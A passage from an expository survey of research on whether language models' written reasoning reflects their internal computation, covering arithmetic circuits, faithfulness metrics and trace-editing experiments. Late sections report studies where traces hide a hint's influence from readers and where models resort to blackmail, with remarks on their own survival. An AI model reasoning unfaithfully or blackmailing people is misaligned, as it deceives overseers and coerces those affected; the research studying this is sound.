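For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. When c is 7, a + b − c is exactly 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. When c is 8, four of the five cosines are negative and the score is about −2. The real network weights the five terms somewhat unequally. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing the five frequencies from the computation, which reduced the network to guessing. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

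They also found that the rotation mechanism formed well before the scores on unseen pairs jumped. For a while the network held both the general method and the memorised answers, and the scores jumped when training removed the memorised ones. A network can therefore contain a rule that doesn't yet determine its answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same method in language models trained on ordinary text. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, both of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and Llama3.1-8B. In all three, the hidden state for a number is close to a "generalised helix", which combines a position on a line with positions on four circles. A full turn of the circles takes 2, 5, 10 and 100 units respectively. The sum 36 + 59 would work like this:

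| Units per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | its last two digits are 95 |

A perfectly precise network would need only the 100-unit circle, but neighbouring numbers on it are just 3.6° apart. They are 36° apart on the 10-unit circle, which makes the last digit much easier to read. The combination resembles Claude's two routes, in that one representation is good for rough size and another for the last digit.

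In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real hidden state with a fitted helix in a run on a different sum. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, a general-purpose statistical summary of the hidden state also worked better than the helix.

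The two accounts of these models are more compatible than they seem. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic on its own, but we would also expect to find it in a network that reads its answer from a 10-unit circle. Nikankin and colleagues treat such periodic features as part of a larger mixture, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats a unified explanation of model arithmetic as an open problem.

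### Which of these networks has the rule?

If having the rule for addition means reliably reaching the right result, Nanda and colleagues' network has it, at least for the 113 numbers it can represent. After training on fewer than a third of the pairs, it could add nearly all of them. GPT-J is less reliable, getting 80.5% of two-number sums below 100 right, while Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. A bag of heuristics may do that well on familiar sums, but nothing guarantees that enough of them will agree on a new one.

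If having the rule means using the textbook procedure, none of these networks has it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, a 2026 philosophy paper, offers a more generous standard. Under it, connections between a model's features count in the model's favour when they mirror real connections in the subject, such as those between a disease and its symptoms. Claude's last-digit table would meet this standard, because adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

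Quine's Danish schoolboys raise the same difficulty. Carrying, rotating and combining two estimates all give the same correct sums, so only mistakes might show which method was used. For example, 31 + 52 involves no carrying, so someone who tends to forget the carried 1 will still get 83, but a network with a poor estimate of the sum's rough size could answer 73 or 93.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found telling mistakes of this sort in Qwen3-4B. This model writes its answers one digit at a time from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. To write the 6 in 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, it needs to know what the other two columns contribute to the hundreds:

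> tens: 2 + 9 + 3 = 14, which contributes 1.4
>
> units: 3 + 2 + 6 = 11, which contributes 0.11
>
> total: 1.51, so the carry is 1

The carry in the textbook rule is a whole number, but the model's hidden states change smoothly with the total, so a total of 0.9 is closer to the next carry than a total of 0.1. When Wen and colleagues had the model add three ten-digit numbers, its wrong digits were typically off by one, and errors were most common where the total was close to a whole number and a little noise could change the carry. A person who forgets to carry has no reason to forget more often at 1.98 than at 1.5. Much of the evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from hidden states. Probes can't prove that the model uses the information they find, but the pattern of mistakes supports the account.

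A network can learn to compute an explicit carry if its training requires one. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. The network stores the carry for the next digit at the space's position. The paper attributes the lack of a systematic carry in large models to training data that did not require them to learn one.

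Written arithmetic can still be faithful if the network fills in each line with heuristics or rotations. A trace shows a rule for getting from one line to the next, and that rule can govern the answer as long as the network uses the result of one line as the input to the next. Similarly, a person who writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" has usually recalled the 15 from memory, but we wouldn't say that their working misrepresents how they did the sum.

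### How one step feeds the next

A model can chain some steps within a single pass. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the expression (4 + 5) * 3, it immediately answered 27. The features for "4 + 5" would normally lead it to write 9, but other features detected that the expression continued, and the model multiplied the 9 by 3 instead. The candle problem has much the same structure, so a model like this one could plausibly solve it without the written step.

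The same study gives stronger evidence that Claude used an intermediate step to answer a geography question. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. A direct link from Dallas to Austin also operated alongside this two-step route. *ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers have found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B.

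Longer chains have to go through the text. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer could pass a result from one written step to the next, and then found the mechanism in networks they had trained. One of their tasks is parity. The network reads a string of 0s and 1s and, for each digit in turn, writes 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 1 0 1 1, the correct trace is 1 1 0 1. Each new state depends only on the previous state and one new digit of the input:

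> sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Suppose the network has written the first two states, 1 and 1. To write the third, it needs the third input digit, but the steps aren't numbered in the text. The attention head in the first layer attends to the marker at the end of the input, and the network uses the distance to that marker to compute which step it has reached. The head in the second layer then retrieves the third input digit, a 1. The second layer's MLP combines this with the latest written state, also a 1, and produces 0. The network then repeats this process for the next step, with that 0 as the latest written state. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head.

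The researchers tested the theoretical design by editing the network's attention patterns. Accuracy stayed perfect when they blocked every route except those in the design, but fell almost to chance when they blocked either of the two key routes. The design also separates the mechanism for moving along the input from the rule F. After training a network to copy its input, they retrained only the second layer's MLP, and the network solved parity perfectly in fewer than 20 passes through the new data. A network trained first on a different iterative problem learned parity in under 300 passes in total, compared with about 1,000 for one trained on parity alone.

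Here the network computes each state from the one before, so its internal reasoning is stepwise. But a different circuit can produce the same trace. A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct parity traces, although an iteration head needs more than one layer. Cabannes and colleagues note that a single layer can solve parity by adding up all the digits at once. A network that did this at every step would write a correct trace of running totals without using the previous total.

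### What a chain-of-thought prompt changes inside the network

Finding such circuits in a language model is much harder, because its hidden states mix many kinds of information. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, tried to separate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Its training minimises the following penalty:

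> penalty = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values in the list)

The second term pushes most of the numbers to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Ideally, each remaining number stands for one recognisable pattern, or feature. The substitute that Lindsey and colleagues used is related, but it predicts the MLPs' output, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input.

Chen and colleagues compared the 70-million and 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, an older open model. They gave each version GSM8K problems both with and without three worked examples before the question. They then took the 20 features that differed most between the two runs, copied their values from the run with examples into the run without them, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed.

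In the larger model, the swap usually made the correct answer more probable. In the smaller one, the effect varied widely across problems, and copying more features made the correct answer less probable on average. The larger model's features were also easier to describe in words when the prompt included the worked examples. The average score for how well a description predicted a feature's activity was 0.056 with examples and −0.013 without. The difference was statistically significant, but 0.056 is very low on a scale that goes up to 1. The smaller model's two scores were almost the same.

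Chen and colleagues swapped hidden states taken from the last token of the prompt, at layer 2 of 32 in the larger model, before the model had written any steps. The swap shows that worked examples change the hidden states in a way that helps the larger model, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that only large models benefit from such examples. It can't show whether the steps a model goes on to write reflect its computation, and two models are too few to establish a trend with size. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models is therefore stronger than the experiment supports.

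One result also raises doubts about the method. In the larger model, swapping features chosen at random often helped more than swapping the 20 or so that differed most. In the paper's example, the gain in log-probability rises from 1.2 to 4.3. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Some of the gain may instead come from passing the hidden state through an imperfect autoencoder, which would affect the output whichever features were swapped. Running the autoencoder without swapping anything would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also trained separate autoencoders for the two kinds of prompt, so it isn't obvious which of their features correspond.

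### Circuits in newer models

Later studies look at models that write longer traces, and at tokens in the middle of those traces. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examines models including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, and at each step of the trace the model picks one or more known facts, applies a rule and adds a new fact. The models were least certain at the tokens where they had to pick a fact, decide whether to pick another, or pick a rule.

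For each of these decisions, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts that were identical in format but called for different choices. They then patched attention heads from the original, or clean, prompt into the run on the altered one, and calculated how much of the original behaviour came back:

> sufficiency = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

Each term is the score of the original choice minus the score of the alternative. A result of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original choice. Patching around 3% of the heads, at the position where the model makes the decision, restored most of the score difference. Patching the same heads in the opposite direction removed most of it. The heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers and more widely spread.

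When the researchers disabled the heads they had found, performance on two established logic benchmarks dropped sharply, whereas disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. The models still wrote traces in the correct format, even though they had evidently lost much of their ability to reason through puzzles, so a correctly formatted trace is poor evidence that these circuits are working.

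*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Suppressing the model's most active autoencoder features damaged both its reasoning and its formatting. When the model was writing out its reasoning, suppression also made the text longer, with more remarks about its own thinking and less information. The difference may be due to the methods. Nguyen and colleagues selected heads for their effect on particular decisions, while a network's most active features may well serve general functions that all of its output depends on.

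Other work has looked for the parts of a network behind particular habits of reasoning. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) found attention heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from which a probe could detect whether a passage was, for example, checking earlier work. Most of these heads were in the deeper layers. This correlation doesn't by itself show that the heads carry out the checking. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds a small circuit for each sentence in a trace by applying attribution graphs to selected tokens.

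It is less clear how these models get from a finished trace to an answer. *CRISP* (2026) examined attention in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as they wrote their final answers. Attention to the reasoning steps gradually fell, while attention to the token that marks the end of the reasoning stayed high. The hidden states at that token may hold a summary of the trace, which would let the model use its reasoning without going back to the individual steps. Attention patterns alone can't confirm this. Testing it requires changing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes.

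## Whether the answer depends on what the steps say

When a model writes its final answer, information from the question can reach that answer by two routes. It may pass through the written steps, as in stepwise reasoning, or bypass them, as in skip-step reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the two routes as arrows between the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A:

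> P → C → A
>
> P → A

Both routes can be available at once, and on an ordinary problem they lead to the same answer. Researchers separate them by editing the trace, hiding part of the text from the model, or making the model write the rest of the trace again. Wang and colleagues edited the trace in their work with toy networks.

Information can also affect the answer through the trace without being mentioned there. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option. They picked 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, each followed by progressively longer portions of its trace. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the portions grew, usually with no jump at any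 one sentence. The hint had evidently biased many small choices in the text. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. The traces helped to cause the answer, but a reader could not have learned from them that a hint had influenced it.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the classic tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

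In one test, researchers cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the assistant for its answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. In the original trace, the assistant multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

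The table shows results for four of the eight sets. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace.

| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
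| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its trace for algebra questions and hardly at all for easy science questions. This dependence had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. On the logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but changing it often changed the answer.

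Two more tests checked whether a trace might help through something other than its meaning. In the first, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the start of each trace. Accuracy stayed about the same, which counts against the idea that the exact wording carried hidden information. In the second, replacing the trace with rows of dots brought no gain over answering directly, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

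The best-known result comes from Lanham and colleagues, who compared the answers that models of different sizes gave with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, answers changed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. The researchers concluded that larger models tend to reason less faithfully, and that getting faithful reasoning may require choosing a less capable model.

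That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. A model that can add 36 and 59 without a trace will answer 95 whether or not it has one, so matching answers don't show whether it used the trace when it had one. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), which repeated the size comparison on other models, points out that this comparison was used in place of the tests that cut the trace short or added mistakes to it. The paper adds that the comparison tests faithfulness only if reasoning written after the answer is settled is less faithful. Lanham and colleagues accept that such reasoning may still be faithful. Xin's box-tracking experiment, which altered the steps, found the opposite trend with model size.

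### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work on any task, without a specially designed edit. They require a faithful trace to be sufficient, complete and necessary. A trace is sufficient if a reader can work out the answer from it, complete if someone who has read it learns nothing more about the answer from the question, and necessary if changing it would change the answer.

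They measure sufficiency by entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace:

> sufficiency = H_q(A | C)

An entropy of 0 means certainty, and two equally likely answers give about 0.69. The q stands for a separate model that reads the trace, so this measure can show that the trace contains the information but not that the original model used it.

For the other two properties, they block the network's attention from the answer either to the question or to the trace, and measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers move:

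> KL-DE = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )
>
> KL-Nec = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

DE stands for "direct effect", which is how much the question influences the answer without going through the trace, and should be low. Nec stands for "necessity" and should be high. Suppose the only candidate answers in the candle problem are 8 and 6, and the model gives 8 a probability of 0.9. If hiding the question lowers that probability to 0.8, KL-DE is about 0.04. If hiding the trace lowers it to 0.5, KL-Nec is about 0.37.

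The second pair of measures uses gradients, which describe how sensitive the result is to very small changes in the input:

> g_t = size of ∂L_A / ∂e_t
>
> Grad-DE = (sum of g_t over the prompt) / (sum over all tokens)
>
> Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the trace) / (sum over all tokens)

Here e_t is the vector that represents token t at the network's input, and L_A is the training penalty on the answer. If slightly changing the vector for the 4 in the trace would change the penalty a lot, and slightly changing the vectors for the times in the question would change it little, Grad-Nec is high and Grad-DE is low.

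As the network processes a trace, the hidden states at those positions pick up information from the question, whether or not the words express it. KL-DE counts this information as part of the trace, because blocking attention from the answer to the question leaves those hidden states in place. The gradient counts it as coming from the question, because it keeps the words of the trace fixed and includes every path from the question to the answer. The gradient is therefore better suited to measuring what the words contribute. But it measures only the effect of tiny changes, and because it adds up over tokens, a longer trace may get a larger share just because of its length.

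To check the measures, Jia and colleagues took hard science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four leading models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By their judgment, 89.4% of the traces from Qwen3-8B did so, against 54.3% from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but as less faithful on KL-Nec. This may be because the hint stays in the prompt when the trace is hidden, so a model may keep the hinted answer even if its trace openly discussed the hint. KL-DE became erratic when a model was almost certain of its answer.

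This is thin support, because a measure with no validity would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. Acknowledging a hint also differs from computing the answer through the trace, as Macar and colleagues' pasted traces show. Jia and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests. They also built training methods intended to make the answer depend more on the trace.

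### Which steps matter

A single score for a trace says nothing about which of its steps did the work. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested steps one at a time. For each of three tasks they took 100 traces and made up to five damaged versions of each by putting an error into one step and deleting everything after it. In one, "15 × 2 = 30" became "15 × 2 = 32". They then measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell:

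> LD = (score of the correct answer − score of its strongest rival) / S
>
> NLDD = 100 × (LD with the clean trace − LD with the damaged one) / |LD with the clean trace|

NLDD stands for normalized logit difference decay. A logit is the score a token gets before the network converts scores into probabilities. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. A value above 100 means that a wrong answer now scores higher than the right one, and a negative value means that the error made the right answer more likely. Ye and colleagues introduce S, a measure of how widely a model's scores vary, to make different models comparable. But S is constant for each model and cancels out of NLDD, so only the division by the clean margin makes models comparable.

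| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Invented categories (PrOntoQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

The paper's text attributes the 84.3 to Llama, but its tables consistently attribute it to DeepSeek. In the category problems, the model is given rules such as "every wumpus is a zumpus" and must judge whether a statement is true. Gemma solved 99% of them, and Ye and colleagues conclude that its reasoning had no effect on its answers. But a score of −52.5 is a large effect in an unexpected direction. The edits may partly explain it. One replaced "every wumpus is a zumpus" with "no wumpus is a zumpus", and a "no" in the last remaining line could push a model towards "false", which is sometimes the right answer.

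Ye and colleagues also looked for a "reasoning horizon", the step at which an error does the most damage and after which steps matter less. They place it 70–85% of the way through the trace, but their own figures vary more than that. The horizon fell at step 5 or 6 of 8 in mathematics, at step 9 or 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task, and at step 11 of 16 for Gemma on the categories task. For the other two models on that task, it fell at the last step, so there were no later steps that could matter less.

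The deletions make these positions hard to interpret. When the error is in step 2, all the later steps are deleted, whereas an error in step 8 leaves seven good steps, which may be enough to give the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score for a late step may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough. In that case, it would be reasonable to cut the final steps to save computing time, as they suggest, but not to call those steps unfaithful.

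Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid artificial errors altogether. They stopped the model before and after each step, had it finish the solution 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is its "advantage", a term from reinforcement learning:

> A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is everything before the step and a is the step. V is the share of continuations from s that reach the original answer, and Q is the share after a is added. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. One remark, about the setup, did not change the probability of its final answer. The other, about the coordinates of a point, raised that probability from about 52% to about 94% because it uncovered a wrong sign.

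Du and colleagues applied this method to 1,800 solutions from each of three small Qwen3 models, covering 180 mathematics problems. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the test solutions from the smallest model, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. Nearly all solutions to AIME problems contained at least one such step, while solutions to the easier GSM8K problems often had none.

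Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader could find these steps from the text. They had language models rate every step, and scored the ratings on a measure where random guessing gets about 0.02. Because they estimated each step's importance from only 50 continuations, even perfect judgement would score around 0.6. The best judge scored about a ninth of that. Models trained for the task scored 0.28–0.30 on solutions with wrong final answers but only 0.065–0.10 on those with right ones. Wrong solutions were probably easier because their consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer.

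Reading a correct solution is a poor way to learn which steps made the model's success more likely. Steps that didn't make it more likely may still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model can evaluate reliably from any point. Computing one part of it is essential, but the model would have done so anyway, so the step has zero advantage, meaning that it doesn't change the model's chance of success.

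The same distinction affects another of their findings. When they switched on the smallest model's longer "thinking" mode, the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each continuation lets the model write out the rest of its working, so the model may still need those steps to reach the answer, just as someone who reliably gets long division right on paper may still need to write it out.

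In another experiment, Du and colleagues asked the model who was in the wrong in each of 100 anecdotes. When the prompt suggested an answer, 15% of traces contained a consequential step, compared with 58% when it didn't. That suggestion stayed in the prompt during every continuation, so it could influence the model again each time, whatever the trace had said so far.

### Right answers after invalid steps

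An incorrect step may also influence an answer. Checking every step is laborious in most natural-language traces, so Puduppully and colleagues used synthetic school math problems, where a program can check the steps. Each problem describes how several quantities depend on one another, such as the number of organs in a manatee and the number of manatees in a salt marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23. The program checks that each step uses only quantities already defined, takes the inputs specified in the problem, and calculates correctly. It also checks that the trace ends with the requested quantity.

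One model learned only from valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. Its results were as follows:

| Operations | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 right answers followed invalid traces. Of those traces, 352 were too badly formed for the program to parse, and 377 used the wrong inputs in at least one step. None of the failures was an arithmetic error, so a person who checked only the sums would have found nothing wrong with about half of these traces.

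The model must have reached some of the right answers by luck. In one problem, the number of manatees in each marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21, so a model that adds the wrong one still gets the right total. With only 23 possible values, such coincidences are common, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. A trace that uses the wrong quantity may therefore be invalid but faithful. Puduppully and colleagues say that they measured validity, not faithfulness.

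They also found a case in which valid traces suggest the wrong rule. The model's solutions almost never included quantities that the question didn't need, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence that such models plan ahead. But every training problem asked for the final quantity, the one on which nothing else depends, so the rules "compute what the question needs" and "compute whatever leads to the final quantity" gave identical traces. To distinguish the two rules, Puduppully and colleagues asked for an intermediate quantity and left the rest of the problem unchanged. In problems with many irrelevant facts, the share of correct solutions that included unneeded steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities led to the final one. The model evidently relied in part on the second rule, which nobody could have discovered from its answers to ordinary questions.

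### Traces that mean nothing

If the meaning of a trace produces the answer, damaging the meaning during training should damage performance. Puduppully and colleagues' experiment largely supports this. Accuracy on the fifteen-operation problems fell to 42.9% when they scrambled half of the sentences in the training traces, and to 0.6% when they scrambled three quarters. But when they scrambled only the first 10% of sentences, the model solved 98.5% of the problems, about as many as with clean traces, although none of its own traces passed the check.

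The first of these results is less surprising than it sounds, because the model could have relied on the readable steps as usual. The program rejects a whole trace if any part is unreadable, but most of each trace was still readable, and even the scrambled part contained the right names and numbers.

Valmeekam and colleagues found that their maze models did well even after training on search records from entirely different mazes. These irrelevant records sometimes led to better results than correct ones on new kinds of maze. Of two models trained on one type of cave-like maze, the one given correct records solved 62.1% of mazes of another cave-like type, while the one given irrelevant records solved 95.4%. On the type they had trained on, they solved 56.2% and 89.1%, respectively.

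Even correct records did not reliably teach the search procedure. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its successful attempts came with a valid record. On mazes that needed records of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of the successes had a valid record. A related test used 100 open grids with no maze, which would be trivial for a model that had learned the search procedure. The maze model tested solved only 5 and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

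Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that intermediate text need not mean the same thing to the model as to a reader. They suggest thinking of it as an addition to the prompt that training selects because it makes a right answer more likely. The experiments show that a model can learn to benefit from irrelevant text. They don't show that a model trained on correct records ignores their content, because those records gave it a usable procedure that the other model lacked. Testing that would require changing a step in the first model's record and seeing whether the path changes.

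The benefit of irrelevant traces also depends on the task, as they brought no such gain in the synthetic mathematics. Maze traces are much longer, so the network performs many more forward passes while writing them. It may use those passes for computation unrelated to the words, though this is a guess that neither study tested.

### When an edit leaves the answer unchanged

Changing a trace can leave the answer the same for several reasons, including the kind of edit used, though researchers often take this result to mean that the trace is unimportant. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences that might prevent it, such as ones expressing doubt or considering alternatives. Sentences written by hand, borrowed from other models or taken from the same model's other traces had little effect. The researchers then resampled from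 the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and some of these sentences eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten insertions left the next stretch of text unaffected 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. A test that uses only artificial edits may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its trace.

A deleted idea can also reappear. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stayed out of the trace, and measured its effect only in traces where it did not return. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared within about four rounds and had almost no effect on the outcome. Plans for the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect. When the researchers had replaced each sentence only once, all types had seemed about equally important.

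Some steps are redundant and still faithful. Suppose the model solves the candle problem and then checks its result by writing "2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8". Deleting the check leaves the answer at 8, but the model may well have computed the sum the way it wrote it. Barez and colleagues would call the line unfaithful because the answer doesn't depend on it, but deleting the line can't show whether it reflects the model's computation.

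Finally, the model may correct the error. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separates open corrections from silent ones. The researchers checked by hand that following each error would lead to a wrong answer. If the model says it has found a mistake and fixes it, the recovery is not evidence of unfaithfulness. A silent recovery is more suspicious, because the model must have got the right number from somewhere other than the altered step. But the model did not write the altered step itself. In a trace that says "5 − 1 = 3 hours" and continues with "2 × 4 = 8", the model may have worked out the 4 again from the question because the 3 was wrong. It might have used the written 4 if nobody had changed it.

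Silent recoveries seem to be uncommon when nobody interferes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for them in models' own solutions. The search found only cases in which the model had probably seen the problem during training and so could have recalled the answer.

Continuations that silently ignore an error are also hard to count. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a language model judged 15,336 continuations that had reached the right answer despite an inserted error. The share it labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, so the distinction is clear enough to a careful reader. They found fewer continuations that openly corrected the error than the judge had under its standard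 instructions. The wording of the instructions did not affect the number of wrong answers.

### When a problem is too hard to solve without the trace

Most of the evidence that models ignore their steps comes from problems they could solve without them. On harder problems, the same tests give different results. The experiment in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* altered one step in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B and had the model continue from there:

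| Problems | Accuracy before the edit | Answers that went wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had changed numbers in the school mathematics and statements in the other two sets, so they also tried changing statements in school mathematics and numbers in a difficult arithmetic task. The changed statements led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time and the changed numbers 64.5% of the time, so the difference came mainly from the problems rather than the type of edit. The continuations that went wrong also reused more of the inserted wording than those that ignored the edit, which makes it less likely that the edits merely disrupted a fragile solution. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed errors less often on all three sets, with a smaller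 gap between easy and hard problems.

A model that follows an error in its trace doesn't necessarily need the trace. Among the exam subjects, answers went wrong most often in "global facts", at 53.7%, and least often in high-school psychology, at 7.5%. Global facts questions require knowledge more than long derivations, and some of the edits simply asserted that a wrong option was correct. A model that is unsure of a fact may accept a confident claim about it, even if it would not otherwise have used its written steps.

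Du and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Emmons, Jenner and others for the view that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. The limited depth of a forward pass is a good reason to expect this. But a model can need to write text without depending on its content. The maze models rarely succeeded without a record, but the record didn't have to be about the maze they were solving.

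The evidence that a model uses a written rule is therefore strongest when the model fails without the trace and its answer also changes to match changes in the steps. The largest Qwen3 models met both conditions on the longer problems in Xin's box-tracking task, so they must have used the arrangement written in the trace to work out the next arrangement.

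## Computation that does not appear in the written steps

Written steps help because they carry results from one forward pass to the next, which lets a model perform more operations in sequence than its number of layers would otherwise allow. But each pass computes far more than one token can express, and some of that computation may determine the answer without appearing in the text.

### What written steps add in principle

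*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) show how much the extra passes add to what a transformer can compute. Both papers treat a transformer as a device that reads a string of n symbols and answers yes or no, and compare it with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), explains that circuits suit transformers because each layer processes all positions in parallel and the number of layers does not grow with the input.

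A transformer that must answer at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by constant-depth circuits that may include majority-vote gates and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Tracking five objects through an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements appears to lie outside this class, which would follow from a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory. Li, Liu and colleagues prove a tighter limit for transformers that answer at once and round every number to a fixed number of bits. On long enough strings, these can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd. Cabannes and colleagues' networks solved this parity task by writing down one state at a time.

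Merrill and Sabharwal's main result covers any number of written steps t:

> TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing about t tokens first. The left side means that this set includes everything a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can do in t steps. The right side means that it includes nothing that needs much more than t + log n units of memory. The consequences depend on how t grows with the length of the input:

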